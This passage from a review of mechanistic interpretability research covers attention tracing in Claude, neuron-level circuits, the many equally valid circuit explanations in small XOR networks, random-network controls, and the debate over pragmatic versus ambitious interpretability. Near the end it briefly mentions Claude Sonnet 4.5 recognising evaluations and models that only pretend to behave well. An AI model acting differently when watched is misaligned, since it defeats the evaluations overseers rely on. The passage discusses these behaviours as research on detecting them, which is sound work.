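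The method also gave an unexpected result when Kamath and colleagues asked Claude whether a banana is yellow. One set of attention heads responded when the colour matched the fruit, and another set responded when it didn't. The researchers found no clear sign that Claude first worked out the banana's colour and then compared it with the one in the question. The same heads helped Claude check whether 18 + 5 = 23. Claude seemed to recognise that 18 and 23 are 5 apart, rather than calculate the sum first. It may therefore use different mechanisms to check sums and to add.

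Self-repair complicates these experiments too. To stop Claude from repeating a name it had seen earlier, the researchers had to steer between 3 and 10 percent of its attention heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many. They suspect later heads had been compensating for the steering.

A head's attention to one position also depends on its scores for all the others, and the method still doesn't automatically identify which of those scores matter. Kamath and colleagues also replaced the transcoders with features of the residual stream at each layer. This makes each head's role easier to calculate, but the connections through MLP layers are no longer simple weighted sums and may hold only for one prompt.

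Outside researchers can now trace attention in a similar way for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability tools. But Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, say the field still lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. They propose splitting the space in which attention heads compare positions into a few interpretable parts.

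### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues traced circuits through the model's own neurons, so they didn't need a replacement model, which could compute its answer differently from the original. Their circuits were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from the MLP layers' outputs.

The method still simplifies the model during the search for important neurons by freezing the attention patterns, the rescaling factors and part of each neuron's response. It therefore can't explain attention any better than the first attribution graphs did. But Arora and colleagues test the finished circuit in the original model.

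One way to test a circuit is to mean-ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. A commenter on the forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that such tests can be too easy to pass. If three omitted components contribute +2, −3 and +1 to a logit, removing all three leaves the logit unchanged, even though each one matters. In a large network, a search can find many sets of components that cancel like this. The commenter suspects that this affects the recent work on neurons but hasn't verified it. Ablating random subsets of the omitted components would be a harder test, because their contributions would usually no longer cancel.

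### Many explanations for one behaviour

Better tools may not be enough if several explanations fit the same model equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens in networks small enough to check exhaustively. The main example is a network that computes XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

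A network can compute even a simple function like XOR in different ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", then combine the results. The question is whether the usual standards of evidence would single out the method the network uses.

The researchers tried the two main strategies in the field:

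- Find a circuit first, then interpret it. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps, for a total of 45,543 explanations.
- Propose an algorithm first, then look for it in the network. They tested just two algorithms and found 159 places where one or the other matched perfectly, even when they changed the network's internal values to see whether its output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed.

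In other small networks, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either, because several were equally simple.

Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, so their totals overstate how much the explanations disagree about the algorithm. But this way of counting doesn't explain why both candidate algorithms passed.

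The implications for language models are less clear. The number of explanations rose with network size but fell when the researchers trained a network on several functions at once, up to four. Language models are far larger and learn a huge number of tasks, so their size suggests more explanations, while their range of tasks suggests fewer. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

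### Asking for more than the right output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which Méloux co-wrote, explains the problem with an even smaller example. A model copies its input to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. The table compares the model with three candidate circuits. When a circuit leaves out a component, that component stays at 0.

| Test | Model | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only | Circuit with both |
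|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who only compares outputs can't tell which of the three circuits is correct. Preferring small circuits rules out the correct one, because it contains both components. The researcher can identify it by setting each component directly.

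A practical rule for researchers is therefore to test explanations with many kinds of intervention and report every explanation that survives. Finding the right interventions is the hard part. The researchers in the example knew in advance that there were two routes, but in a large model, spare routes may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows beforehand where to look.

The arithmetic studies show a milder version of the problem. Clocks, pizzas and bags of heuristics began as rival explanations, but later work showed that some of them describe the same neurons. Two explanations that fit the evidence may be compatible, so before treating them as rivals, it helps to check whether they predict different results under any intervention.

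### Random networks as a control

The salmon in the paper's title comes from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and analysed the scan with methods that were standard at the time. They found regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because they had made many comparisons without correcting for results that would look significant by chance.

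*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability needs a similar check, in which researchers apply a method to a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any mechanism the method finds there is an artefact. To make this a statistical test, they repeat the analysis on *B* random networks and count the number, *n*, that score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

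p = (1 + n) / (B + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. If none of them matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applied the test to probes, using 100 random networks each time. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older Google language model, predicted whether a film review was positive better than guessing would, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions of the model. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat the random versions only on the middle layers. Probes that predicted the map coordinates of places from Pythia-160M clearly beat the random versions by the final layers.

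Probes can succeed on a random network because the input already contains much of the answer. Words such as "awful" reveal the tone of a review, and they remain distinguishable after passing through random layers. A probe's success on BERT is therefore not evidence that BERT computed the information about tone, although BERT may still contain it.

The same concern applies to any probe used to read an answer or a rhyme from a model's activity. It applies less to steering results that change a couplet, since a random network can't write couplets, but those results also need controls, as Jacopin's tests with random features showed.

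The paper acknowledges that passing the test is only a first step. A method can perform far better on a trained network than on random ones and still return one of many explanations that fit equally well.

### Finding a fact and editing it

In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to change it. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching in which researchers blur the subject of a factual prompt with noise and then restore the model's activity one piece at a time. The places where this brings back the right answer are supposed to be where the model stores the fact, and earlier researchers had used them to choose which layers to edit.

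Hase and colleagues found that the tracing results did not help in choosing which MLP layer to edit when replacing one fact with another. They could often overwrite a fact by editing layers where tracing had not located it. For one variant of the task, the tracing results were somewhat related to editing success, but which layer was edited was a much better predictor.

One explanation, from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, is that the effect of restoring a component is well defined and researchers can measure it correctly. But that measurement can't establish that the component is the only place where the model stores the fact if other components could also produce the answer. Editing also tests something different, because a change anywhere between the prompt and the output might override a fact, wherever the model first retrieves it.

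This limits what a successful edit can prove. Steering the "rabbit" features at the line break shows that they can change the rhyme, but not that the plan exists only there or that the line break is the best place to change it.

### Biology, pragmatism and ambition

Researchers draw different conclusions from these difficulties. Lindsey and colleagues compare their work to biology because training, like evolution, is a simple process that produces intricate mechanisms nobody designed. They describe the complexity behind even simple responses as their most consistent finding and think only an enormous graph could describe a model faithfully. On this view, much of the complexity is in the models themselves, and the field needs better tools for examining them and careful description before it can have a general theory.

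The best argument for this approach is that researchers often don't know what to look for. They had expected Claude to improvise its rhymes, and a tool designed only to test that idea might have missed the planned words. Lindsey and colleagues saw cross-layer transcoders as a step toward quite different methods that would replace them. The Jacobian lens is one such method. Case studies can only show that a model uses a mechanism on some prompts. The researchers say that if their methods found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only slight evidence that the model was safe.

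Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in late 2025 that it had moved away from trying to completely reverse engineer models. In its pragmatic approach, the team starts from a concrete safety problem, chooses a task on which it can measure progress, and tries the simplest method first. One of the team's examples is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised that researchers were evaluating it. Anthropic used steering to suppress this recognition and checked whether the model then behaved worse, which didn't require a full account of the model's circuits.

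Unlike an appealing diagram, a measurable task also gives researchers a way to discover that they are wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatic outlook but points out that a method can appear useful on a benchmark for reasons unrelated to its explanation, so these tests also need random controls.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the more ambitious aim shortly after the DeepMind announcement. He argued that a real understanding of mechanisms can distinguish between explanations that fit the same outward behavior, such as that a model is behaving well or that it is only pretending to. He also expects future models to differ greatly from current ones, and researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

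Gao's own approach is to train models that are easier to understand. In *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, he and his colleagues trained small language models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks are then often small enough for a person to follow neuron by neuron. Such models are too expensive to train at the scale of the leading ones, so the team mainly hopes to build a moderately large model, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, that people can understand completely.

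Researchers who want to identify the true mechanism need evidence that singles it out, and the XOR networks show that evidence can fail to do this even in a tiny model. The true mechanism may be easier to identify in sparse models because they have fewer connections that could form alternative routes, but this has not yet been tested at scale.

These models also help show how much of the complexity is unavoidable. A sparse model can perform simple tasks with few connections, so those tasks don't always require tangled circuits. But *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the conference version of the work, reports that making the weights sparser also makes a model less capable. Some of the tangle may therefore be how ordinary models fit so many abilities into a limited number of neurons. If so, better tools could describe it more accurately but couldn't remove it.
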